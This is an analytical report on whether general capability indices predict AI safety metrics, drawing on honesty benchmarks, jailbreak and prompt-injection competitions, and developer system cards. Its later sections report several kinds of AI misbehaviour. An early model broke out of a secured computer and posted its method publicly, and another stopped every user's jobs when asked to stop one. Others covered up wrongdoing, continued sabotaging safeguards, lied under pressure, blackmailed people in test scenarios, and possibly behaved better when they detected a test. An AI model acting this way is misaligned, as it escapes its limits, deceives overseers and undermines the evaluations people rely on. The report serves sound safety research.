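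These results follow the best models over time, and they show that cyber capability has risen over the same years as the indices. They don't show whether, among models released at about the same time, those with higher index scores are better at cyberattacks. The WMDP correlations and the overlap between coding and hacking make that likely, but the strength of the relationship is less certain for practical attacks than for cyber knowledge, where the correlation is 0.86.

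Capabilities that depend on a chain of steps may be harder to predict. On AISI's benchmark of the skills needed for self-replication, the best models in late 2025 were good at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. The average score across these skills could rise steadily with a general capability index while failure at the weakest step still prevented self-replication.

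### Honesty and other propensities

TruthfulQA scores rise with capability partly because the benchmark mostly measures accuracy, which is easy to confuse with honesty. A model that gives a false answer because it has learned something wrong is inaccurate but not dishonest, since dishonesty means contradicting what the model otherwise treats as true.

MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a factual claim and a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The evaluators also ask the model about the claim several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. "Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is accurate if the belief matches the facts.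 On a sample of 150 examples, manual labels agreed with the automated scoring 86% of the time.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues compared 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Compute is only a proxy for a capability index, although *Safetywashing* reported a correlation of 0.97 between compute and base models' capability scores. Compute may be a worse proxy for newer models, whose capability also depends on how long they reason.

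MASK's scoring probably exaggerates the decline in honesty. It doesn't count a model as lying if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often. Suppose two models are equally likely to lie when they have a consistent belief, and each does so on 40% of those claims. If the smaller model has consistent beliefs about half of all the claims, it lies on 20% of them and gets an honesty score of 80%. If the larger model has consistent beliefs about 90%, it lies on 36% and scores 64%.

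General capability can't easily explain why some leading models lie more than others. Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but lied roughly as often. Adding one line that asked the model to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12%, a change that would not appear in an index of its underlying capability.

Other propensities have weaker or less stable relationships with capability. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safe conduct. Among the highest-rated models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the worst propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet did much better than most models with higher ratings.

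Wang and Han also placed models in fictional situations in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, avoiding such behaviour correlated at −0.44 with general knowledge, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. After the team added 19 more models, the correlation for all 40 was −0.16. The 95% intervals for both figures include zero, and the difference between them could be due to chance. A forecaster therefore has little reason to expect a new model with a higher index score to do better or worse on this measure.

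### Resistance to attack

Public competitions provide the largest body of evidence on resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and services. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour.

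The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks as a benchmark, ran it on 19 models and compared the success rates with GPQA scores. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but the organisers considered the relationship too inconsistent to rely on. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in their resistance to attack, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

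Such a test separates models less well when attackers get more attempts. With one attempt per behaviour, attackers succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models, which left few differences for an index to predict. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded more often (27% of sessions) than attacks made directly in conversation (6%).

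A later competition tested only hidden attacks, which participants also had to conceal from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, across 13 models and 272,000 attempts. Capability was again only weakly correlated with resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest to attack.

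Testing errors can distort these comparisons. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions that covers 19 models, gives an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% when fixed rules do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so its low rate is not evidence of resistance.

Jailbreak resistance is also only weakly correlated with capability. Across 21 models, Wang and Han found a correlation of 0.08 between general knowledge and resistance to three published jailbreak methods. Across 41 models it was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. *Safetywashing* had found a weak negative relationship among chat models. The change is consistent with developers putting more effort into safeguarding their strongest models, but the two studies can't establish this because they used different models and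 attacks.

AISI's findings suggest that a model's developer is a better guide to the strength of its safeguards than its general capability is. AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but it also reports that the strength of safeguards varies greatly with the provider, the type of harmful request and whether anyone can download the model. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI also observed that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

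Wang and Han compared jailbreak resistance across seven developers with at least three models each. After they adjusted for general knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about 57% of the remaining variation. This figure is rough because each developer contributed only a few models, and the general-knowledge score may miss other abilities that differ between developers. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. A forecaster estimating a new model's resistance to attack would therefore probably learn more from the same developer's previous model than from the new model's index score.

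## Why can a close fit across models disagree with the trend over releases?

An index can fit a safety metric closely across dozens of models and still predict the wrong direction of change for one developer's next release. One reason is that developers differ from each other in lasting ways, and a fit across models mixes those differences with the changes from one release to the next. The other is that indices and many safety metrics have risen over the same years, and two series that both rise steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated.

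### Differences between developers

In this hypothetical example, three developers have each released three models. The metric is a failure rate, the percentage of tests in which a model breaks a safety rule.

| Developer | Index values | Failure rates (%) | Average index | Average failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140, 145, 150 | 40, 37, 34 | 145 | 37 |
| B | 145, 150, 155 | 50, 47, 44 | 150 | 47 |
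| C | 150, 155, 160 | 60, 57, 54 | 155 | 57 |

At every developer, the failure rate falls by 3 points each time the index rises by 5, a slope of −0.6. But the developers' average failure rate rises by 10 points at each step from A to B to C, while their average index rises by 5, a slope of +2.0. A level fit through all nine models (the pooled line) has a slope of +0.7.

Suppose C's next model scores 165 on the index. The pooled line passes through the overall average, a failure rate of 47% at an index of 150, so it predicts a failure rate of 47 + 0.7 × 15 = 57.5%. C's last model failed 54% of the time, and C's own trend predicts 54 − 0.6 × 5 = 51% for the next one. The pooled line therefore predicts that the next model will be worse than the last, while C's own trend predicts that it will be better.

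C's residuals from the pooled line are +13, +6.5 and 0. Its latest model lies exactly on the line, so adding back its last residual doesn't fix the forecast. The warning sign is that every developer's residual falls by 6.5 points with each release.

The pooled line's poor fit to these nine models, with an R-squared of 0.22, might make a forecaster cautious, but that warning can disappear when safety metrics are missing, as they are for many real models. If evaluators had tested only each developer's newest model, the data would be 34% at 150, 44% at 155 and 54% at 160. A line with a slope of +2.0 fits those three points exactly, with an R-squared of 1. It predicts a failure rate of 64% for C's next model, so the line with the best fit gives the forecast furthest from C's own trend.

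### Where the pooled slope comes from

A regression slope is a sum of products divided by a sum of squares. For each model, the product is the difference between its index and the average index, multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and the average failure rate. The square is the index difference squared. Each difference can be split into the model's difference from its developer's average and that developer average's difference from the overall average. The terms that mix these two parts cancel out in the sums, because the models' differences from their developer's average add up to zero for each developer.

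Let W be the sum of the squared index distances within developers, and B the corresponding sum between developers, counted once per model. Then

pooled slope = (W × within slope + B × between slope) / (W + B)

Each developer in the example contributes 25 + 0 + 25 = 50 to W, for a total of 150. B is 3 × (25 + 0 + 25), also 150. The weights are equal, so the pooled slope is halfway between −0.6 and +2.0.

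The weights depend on which models are in the data. If each developer had five releases instead of three, with the same spacing and the same averages, W would be 750 and B would be 250. The pooled slope would fall from 0.7 to 0.05, even though the differences between developers and the trend within each developer stayed the same. A pooled slope can drift over the years only because each developer's release history gets longer.

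The pattern in the example would arise if C built the most capable models but put the least effort into preventing this kind of failure, while all three developers improved with each release. Lasting differences between developers' safeguards are plausible, since Wang and Han found that jailbreak resistance varied widely from one developer to another.

### Ecological correlation and Simpson's paradox

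In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more errors when typing faster. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (2019), a blog post by a clinical psychologist, uses typing data to make this point and extends it to anxiety and depression. The two correlate strongly across people, but that doesn't show that they rise and fall together in each person.

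The classic demonstration comes from the 1930 United States census. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson compared correlations across people with correlations across places, which he called ecological correlations. About 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, so being foreign-born had a correlation of +0.118 with illiteracy. Across the nine regions of the country, however, the percentage of foreign-born residents had a correlation of −0.619 with the percentage of illiterate residents, because immigrants lived mainly in regions where illiteracy was low.

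The gap between group and individual correlations can widen as the groups get larger. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine regions. Charts that plot one average per developer or per year will probably also show stronger correlations than charts of single models, because averaging removes the variation that weakens the correlation among single models.

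Robinson also derived a formula that links the correlations. Applied to developers and rearranged, it is

r = η₁η₂ × (between correlation) + √(1 − η₁²) × √(1 − η₂²) × (within correlation)

Here η₁² is the share of the index's variance that lies between developers, and η₂² is the same share for the metric. In the three-developer example, they are 0.50 and 0.92. The between correlation is +1 and the within correlation is −1, so r = 0.68 − 0.20, or about 0.47. Squaring this gives the R-squared of 0.22. The positive part is larger mainly because the failure rate varies much more between developers than within them.

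Robinson concluded that a correlation across groups cannot replace one across individuals, because the two are equal only in unusual circumstances. Forecasters face a slightly different problem, because they have data on individual models. They want to know about changes over one developer's releases, but a pooled fit mixes those changes with differences between developers.

### Mundlak's two slopes

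The economist Yair Mundlak met the same problem on farms. A farm with better management may hire more workers and also produce more from each of them, so a comparison across farms exaggerates what an extra worker adds. His solution separates the two slopes by including each group's average in the regression. In the form that Stata's blog gives, applied to developers, the equation is

Y = a + β × (index) + θ × (developer's average index) + error

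β is the slope within developers, and θ is the difference between the two slopes. The example gives β = −0.6 and θ = 2.6, with a = −253. If θ is zero, the two slopes are equal and the pooled line does no harm. Mundlak's test asks whether the estimate of θ is too far from zero to be due to chance.

For C's next model, the equation gives −253 − 0.6 × 165 + 2.6 × 155 = 51%, the same as C's own trend. C's average has to stay at 155, its value in the fitted data, because it represents C's lasting characteristics. Including the new model would raise the average to 157.5 and the forecast to 57.5%.

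The within-developer slope is the relevant one for a developer's next release, but it is harder to estimate. If the metric has measurement noise of 6 points, as in the earlier worked example, the slope from one developer's three releases has a standard error of 6 / √50 = 0.85, which is larger than the slope's magnitude of 0.6. Assuming all three developers share the same slope reduces the standard error to 0.49, but the data could still hardly distinguish −0.6 from zero. For a developer with no measured releases, there is no within-developer trend to use, and the pooled line may be the best guide available.

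### A common trend

The second cause can arise even with one developer. In this hypothetical example, a developer has released six models at regular intervals, and the metric is a score on a test of a dangerous capability.

| Release | Index | Metric | Change in index | Change in metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 136 | 13 | +6 | +3 |
| 3 | 141 | 18 | +5 | +5 |
| 4 | 147 | 21 | +6 | +3 |
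| 5 | 150 | 27 | +3 | +6 |
| 6 | 156 | 30 | +6 | +3 |

The index and the metric have a correlation of 0.99, but their changes from one release to the next have a correlation of −0.95. The metric rose most when the index rose least. A forecaster who relied on the 0.99 correlation would expect an unusually small index gain to come with a small rise in the metric, but at release 5 it came with a large one.

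The first correlation is high because both series rise at every release. The release number, from 1 to 6, correlates with the metric slightly more closely than the index does (0.996 compared with 0.987). In this example, the index adds nothing to a forecast based on the release number.

When two series both rise steadily, a longer release history strengthens the correlation between them, even if their deviations from trend are unrelated. More data would normally help to expose a chance correlation. If a series gains g points at each of n releases, the trend alone gives it a variance of g²(n² − 1)/12, so doubling the number of releases roughly quadruples that variance. Suppose two series each gain 5 points per release and deviate from their trends by about 5 points, with no relation between the two sets of deviations. The correlation between the series will be around 0.74 over six releases,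 0.92 over twelve and 0.97 over twenty.

### Spurious regression

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, studied high correlations between quantities that change over time but have no sensible connection. According to Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, Yule's simulations showed that for some kinds of series, the correlation between two independent series does not converge to zero as the series get longer.

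Two unrelated series can be strongly correlated even without a steady upward trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series can move far from its starting point and stay there. Two independent random walks often move in the same or opposite directions for long stretches, which produces a large positive or negative correlation.

Granger and Newbold measured how often unrelated random walks appear related in a standard statistical test. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* reports that they generated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one series in each pair on the other. They then checked the t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 in either direction as evidence of a real relationship, because in ordinary data this would happen by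 chance only about 5% of the time. In the simulation, 77 of the 100 pairs passed that threshold, and 19 had a t-statistic above 7.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, complained that economists often published regressions with a high R-squared and a very low Durbin–Watson statistic. This statistic compares each residual with the next. It is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each resembles the one before, as happens when two series drift apart and stay apart.

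However, two series can share a trend and still give a normal Durbin–Watson value. In the six-release example, the statistic is about 2.9 because both series rise steadily and the residuals alternate in sign. Checking only for wandering residuals would therefore miss the shared trend.

### What release-to-release changes can hide

The usual remedy is differencing, or analysing the changes from one release to the next instead of the scores themselves. A steady trend adds the same amount to every change, so it no longer affects the correlation. But differencing can hide a real relationship, particularly if the changes are noisy or the safety metric changes later than the benchmarks.

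Noise matters more for changes because each change contains the errors of two measurements. Suppose the metric rises by 0.8 points for every index point, and the developer's true index gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise in a single measurement is 1 point for the index and 6 for the metric, the noise in a change is 1.4 points for the index and 8.5 for the metric. The expected correlation between measured changes in the two is then only about 0.15. A forecaster would need roughly 170 changes to distinguish this from zero, and no developer has released nearly that many models.

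A delay between a change in the index and its effect on the metric can even reverse the sign of the correlation. A developer might improve general coding skill in one release and adapt it to security work in the next. In the six-release example, changes in the index and the metric from the same release have a correlation of −0.95. Pairing each change in the metric with the change in the index one release earlier gives a correlation of +0.79. That second figure comes from only four pairs, but six releases are too few to tell whether the relationship is negative or is positive with a delay.

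Changes also depend on the spacing of index values, which can be wrong even when the ranking of models is right. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for AI services that adjusts for quality using a capability scale similar to the ECI. Zhu then removed six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models because their results showed signs of contamination (models may have seen the test questions in training). The ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998).

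The estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices changed much more. Under two of Zhu's three methods for handling errors in the capability scale, removing the benchmarks lowered the annual rate of decline by 0.40 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. The contribution from rising capability fell by about half. The third method gave a smaller change, with an interval that included zero. A safety forecast that multiplies an index gain by a slope also depends on the spacing between scores, so nearly perfect agreement about rankings is weak evidence that two versions of an index will give similar forecasts.

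### Cointegration

Some wandering series stay close to each other. Econometricians call two series cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed level, but some combination of them, such as the metric minus 0.8 times the index, keeps returning to one. For example, the price of wheat in each of two cities may drift for years, but the gap between the prices stays small because traders buy wheat where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive.

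*Co-integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) connected this idea to models in which a gap between two series affects their next changes. If a safety metric and an index were cointegrated, a metric that was unusually high for its index value would tend to move back towards the line. If half of any deviation disappeared by the next release, a residual of 6 points would shrink to 3 and then to 1.5. Ignoring measurement noise, a forecaster should then set r, the fraction of the last residual to carry forward, to 0.5.

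With few releases, a temporary pattern can easily look like a return to the line. In the three-developer example, C's residuals from the pooled line go from +13 to +6.5 to 0, as they would in a correction, but A's go from 0 to −6.5 to −13, so A is moving away from the line at the same rate.

Cointegration would justify using the levels of the index and the metric, but release histories are usually too short to test for it. With only six values, a residual that slowly returns to its average looks much like one that wanders. Two series that each rise at a steady pace always have a combination that stays constant, even if they are unrelated, so a stable combination is informative only if the pace of the series has varied.

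### How much of general capability is release date?

A common trend also affects data on many developers' models, because newer models tend to score higher on almost everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured the size of this effect using Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, which lists a model separately for each of its reasoning settings. Zhu kept 421 of these configurations and 12 benchmarks, and based the main results on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

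Zhu used factor analysis to test whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling requests at a bank, measure something different from the other eight. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but tries to separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. A standard rule that compares the data with random numbers supported only one factor. To see how dominant that factor was, Zhu also fitted a model with three factors, in which the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

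Models released later tended to score higher on this main factor, and release date alone explained about half of the variation in scores (R-squared = 0.505).

Zhu then applied date adjustment by regressing each benchmark on release date and repeating the factor analysis on the residuals, which are the parts of the scores that release date does not predict. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial effect, and reported that the result narrowly missed it.

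The size of the drop also depended on which models Zhu included. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the sample had 89 models and the drop was 24.1 points. Among the 58 models with known training compute, the drop was 16.5 points, or 9.3 when Zhu also adjusted for compute. Zhu thinks the adjustment shrinks the drop because later models are larger, so date and compute explain much of the same variation.

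A formula for two benchmarks helps to explain why so much of the general factor can survive. If both benchmarks have a correlation of d with release date and a correlation of r with each other, their correlation after date adjustment is

(r − d²) / (1 − d²)

The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. If each benchmark's correlation with release date, d, is 0.7, roughly what an R-squared of 0.505 implies, the correlation after adjusting for date is (0.79 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.59. Date would explain all of the agreement between two such benchmarks if each had a correlation of about 0.89 with it. Models released at about the same time therefore still seem to differ in general capability, although by less than the raw correlations suggest.

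### One index or several factors?

Zhu also tested how well a single number calculated from 11 benchmarks predicts the twelfth, leaving out each benchmark in turn. For the four work benchmarks, release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%.

The improvement from three factors was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The improvement was slightly larger on average for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. These results came from linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the simple average on all four work benchmarks. The linear results are probably more reliable, because the tree methods made larger errors overall and 96 configurations are few for such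 flexible methods to learn from.

The gap between 46% and 77% matters more to a forecaster than the last 4 points, because it shows that an index can provide a lot of information that release date doesn't. However, Zhu predicted each fifth of the configurations from the other four fifths, rather than later models from earlier ones. The test therefore supports filling in a missing score for an existing model more than forecasting a future release.

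### Adjusting for size instead of date

Zhu based the adjustment for date on an earlier analysis that adjusted for model size. Most developers of leading models no longer publish parameter counts, but developers of open-weight models do. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used Open LLM Leaderboard results on 19 groups of reasoning tasks. For each group, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the residuals between groups. The average correlation fell from 0.64 for the scores to 0.48 for the residuals, so size accounted for some of the agreement between the tasks, but most of it remained.

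In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and had an R-squared of 0.474 with size. In the model Kearns proposed, which includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and scores, the largest factor accounted for only 41%.

The adjustment for size does not explain this fall, because a version with the S-shaped relationship and no size term gave the same 41%. Zhu had mistakenly attributed the fall to that adjustment when setting the 15-point threshold. The published paper corrects the reading of Kearns but keeps the threshold.

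The same kind of transformation had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share of the variation from 74.5% to 91.8%. Because the choice of scale can change this share more than adjusting for date does, the share is an unreliable measure of how much a common trend matters. The fall in the average correlation is easier to interpret.

Kearns also compared predictions for task groups left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using Kearns's own model. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, but both did much better than size alone, as Zhu's average did much better than timing and scale.

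### Date adjustment also removes real progress

Release date is a proxy for whatever developers improved between one model and the next, including training data, algorithms and post-training, and causes nothing by itself. Zhu therefore stresses that adjusting for release date removes real progress as well as coincidence.

Suppose coding skill improves by the same amount every month and is the only thing that affects either an index or a measure of cyberattack ability. The two would be as closely related as possible, but after date adjustment only measurement noise would remain in either series, and their correlation would be close to zero. A forecaster who concluded from this that the index was irrelevant would be wrong, and would not anticipate the faster rise in cyberattack ability if coding progress suddenly sped up.

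A low correlation after adjusting for release date means only that the index adds little to a forecast based on date. This matters when a forecaster wants to know which of two models released in the same month is more dangerous, but less when forecasting next year's models, as long as progress continues at the same pace.

When all the releases come from one developer, adjusting for date can leave almost no variation in the index to analyse. In the six-release example, the release number explains 99.4% of the variation in the index. If a forecaster includes both in a regression, only the remaining 0.6% determines the slope on the index, and the slope's standard error is about 13 times as large as it would be without the release number, given the same amount of noise. After adjustment for release number, the index and the metric have a correlation of −0.92, but this depends on deviations of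 about one index point, which are no larger than the assumed measurement noise.

Using many developers gives more variation but brings back the first cause, lasting differences between developers. Suppose the three developers in the earlier example released their models on the same three dates. Adjusting for date would remove each developer's progress and leave only the lasting differences between them, so the slope would rise from +0.7 to +2.0, even further from the −0.6 within each developer. Adjusting for both date and developer would leave no variation in the index, because each developer gained exactly 5 points every time. Only releases whose index gains were unusually large or small for their developer could show whether the metric follows the index or the release date.

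## What do single developers' release histories show?

To estimate a trend across one developer's models, a forecaster needs results from a safety test that the developer repeated on successive models. These results come mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A card often includes results for a few older models, and comparisons within a card are the most reliable because the developer usually ran the same version of the test on every model listed. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's results from 2026, some safety metrics improved as capability rose, some got worse, and others changed direction from one release to the next.

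### Prompt injection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares how often prompt injection worked against four models that the company released within about two months. In the table, the columns for coding, computer use and browsing give the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The last column comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark and gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. All four models used extended reasoning and had no extra safeguards.

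| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | Coding | Computer use | Browsing | Gray Swan, 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | lower | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | lower | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |

The AECI doesn't distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5, because their 95% intervals (158.0 to 167.3 and 157.3 to 165.4, respectively) overlap almost completely. Opus 5 is substantially stronger than Opus 4.8. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below its Opus and Mythos models.

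From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, capability rose and all four kinds of attack became less successful. The other two models don't fit this pattern, so looking only at the Opus models could lead a forecaster to conclude that resistance rises with capability. Browser attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5, at nearly the same AECI. Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the four to attack in coding and browsing, but the easiest on the Gray Swan benchmark.

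General capability also doesn't easily explain the change from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 16 in coding but hardly changed in browsing. Training against particular kinds of attack would explain this better, although the card doesn't establish that it was the cause.

Some of the differences are less certain than the decimal places make them look. In computer use, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while the successes against Mythos 5 came from four scenarios. The difference between one scenario and four could easily be due to chance. The browsing difference is much more certain, because the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 71 against Mythos 5.

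The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. With extended reasoning, the success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing.

Anthropic's strongest safeguards screen the material that reaches the model and block dangerous actions. In browsing, they removed nearly all of the variation between models in how often attacks succeeded. With the safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.08% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against the other three models. A forecast of the risk to users with these safeguards would depend on whether the safeguards keep working, and the models' index scores would add very little.

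### Equal index values, unequal dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities usually follow general capability more closely than resistance to attack does, but Mythos 5 and Opus 5 also differ in their cyber capabilities. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity. It is better than Opus 4.8 at finding software vulnerabilities, but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Anthropic found a similar gap in biology. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had comparable scores on automated tests, so the company gave each a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 attempted the project twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, and in the other it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing. Three runs are too few to measure the gap, but Anthropic used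 the result as evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model in this field. A forecaster who relied on the AECI would have rated the two about equally dangerous.

### A release that became easier to attack

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) that the model was more capable than Opus 4.7 on nearly all evaluations but somewhat less robust to prompt injection in several settings where it acts as an agent. The company adds that its safeguards closed the gap in practice.

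Other safety metrics improved in the same release. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, the company said the new model was about four times less likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned.

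Capability rose from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and again from 4.8 to 5, while resistance to prompt injection fell and then rose. A line through the first two models would have predicted a further fall. Honesty about code rose with capability from 4.7 to 4.8, so whether safety rose or fell with capability at that step depended on the safety metric.

### Why figures from different cards rarely line up

A longer history would help, but combining results from several cards can suggest changes that never happened. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February card reports that all 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. The July card reports a 7.03% success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding. Together, the two figures seem to show that resistance fell sharply within two releases.

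The attacker may account for much of that difference. The July test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts. Shade had already attacked earlier models in the same scenarios before Anthropic used it against the latest ones. This can also distort comparisons within a card. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, it faced attacks fitted to its own weaknesses, while Opus 5 faced attacks developed against other models.

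The unit of measurement can also change. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeds 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts is 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%. It is lower because in some scenarios every attempt fails.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attacks succeeded independently, at least one of fifteen would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Converting the single-attack rate into the fifteen-attack rate requires knowing how the successes cluster.

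Graders also make mistakes, which may be one reason why Opus 4.5 has two different scores on Cybench. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it had found successful answers marked as wrong, so its new figures might not match earlier ones.

Developers replace tests as models approach the maximum score. By July, Anthropic had retired an older Gray Swan benchmark on which its models scored at or near the best possible result, made its test of online influence campaigns harder, and dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A series therefore tends to end just as models get good at the test, so the data needed to see where its relationship with the index flattens are missing. The AECI also changes because Anthropic refits the whole index for each new card, although it says the shifts are well within the error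 bars.

If one card compares Opus 4.7 with 4.8 and a later card compares 4.8 with 5, a forecaster can link the two changes without comparing scores across the cards. This reliably gives the direction of each change, but it is only a partial solution because the sizes may be on different scales.

### Lower failure rates and higher risk

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a metric improving while the risk grew. In April, Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also as probably the one posing the greatest alignment-related risk.

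Much of the evidence for the first claim came from an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model in simulated situations that might lead it to misbehave. Most of the audit's failure rates were lower than for Opus 4.6. Attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often, and behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. Capability rose over the same release, with the CyberGym score increasing from 67% to 83%.

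Mythos Preview did worse than earlier models on some tests. In one outside evaluation, testers started each model partway through a conversation in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards. Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, found that early versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue only a given goal in a competitive setting.

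Anthropic explains its two claims by comparing the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. When a more capable model misbehaves, it can do more damage. It also tends to solve problems in ways that ordinary users find harder to check, and people give it more access and supervise it less. A simple formula separates these effects:

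expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one, but people give it twice as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does three times as much damage. Expected harm triples, even though a chart of failure rates would make the model look twice as safe. An index might help predict the harm per failure, since skill at hacking or running software affects how much damage a model can do. The number of tasks depends on how people use the model.

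Incidents during Anthropic's internal use illustrate the difference. A simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

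### Why the audit missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic did not realise how risky the early versions were when it first used them internally. In its audit, it had difficulty simulating long working sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. A separate 24-hour review before internal use also missed the most worrying behaviour.

Rare failures are hard to find in any test. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool. If they were equally rare in an audit, 100,000 test conversations would have at least a 90% chance of containing none. Audits are designed to provoke failures, so the chance of finding one may be higher, but only if the audit includes the kind of situation that causes them.

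Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's internal workings and estimated that, in about 29% of conversations in its main behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test. If models behave better when they detect a test, and more capable models detect tests more often, the measured failure rate could fall without any change in behaviour in real use. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models, so this estimate can't be used to judge whether detection had become more common.

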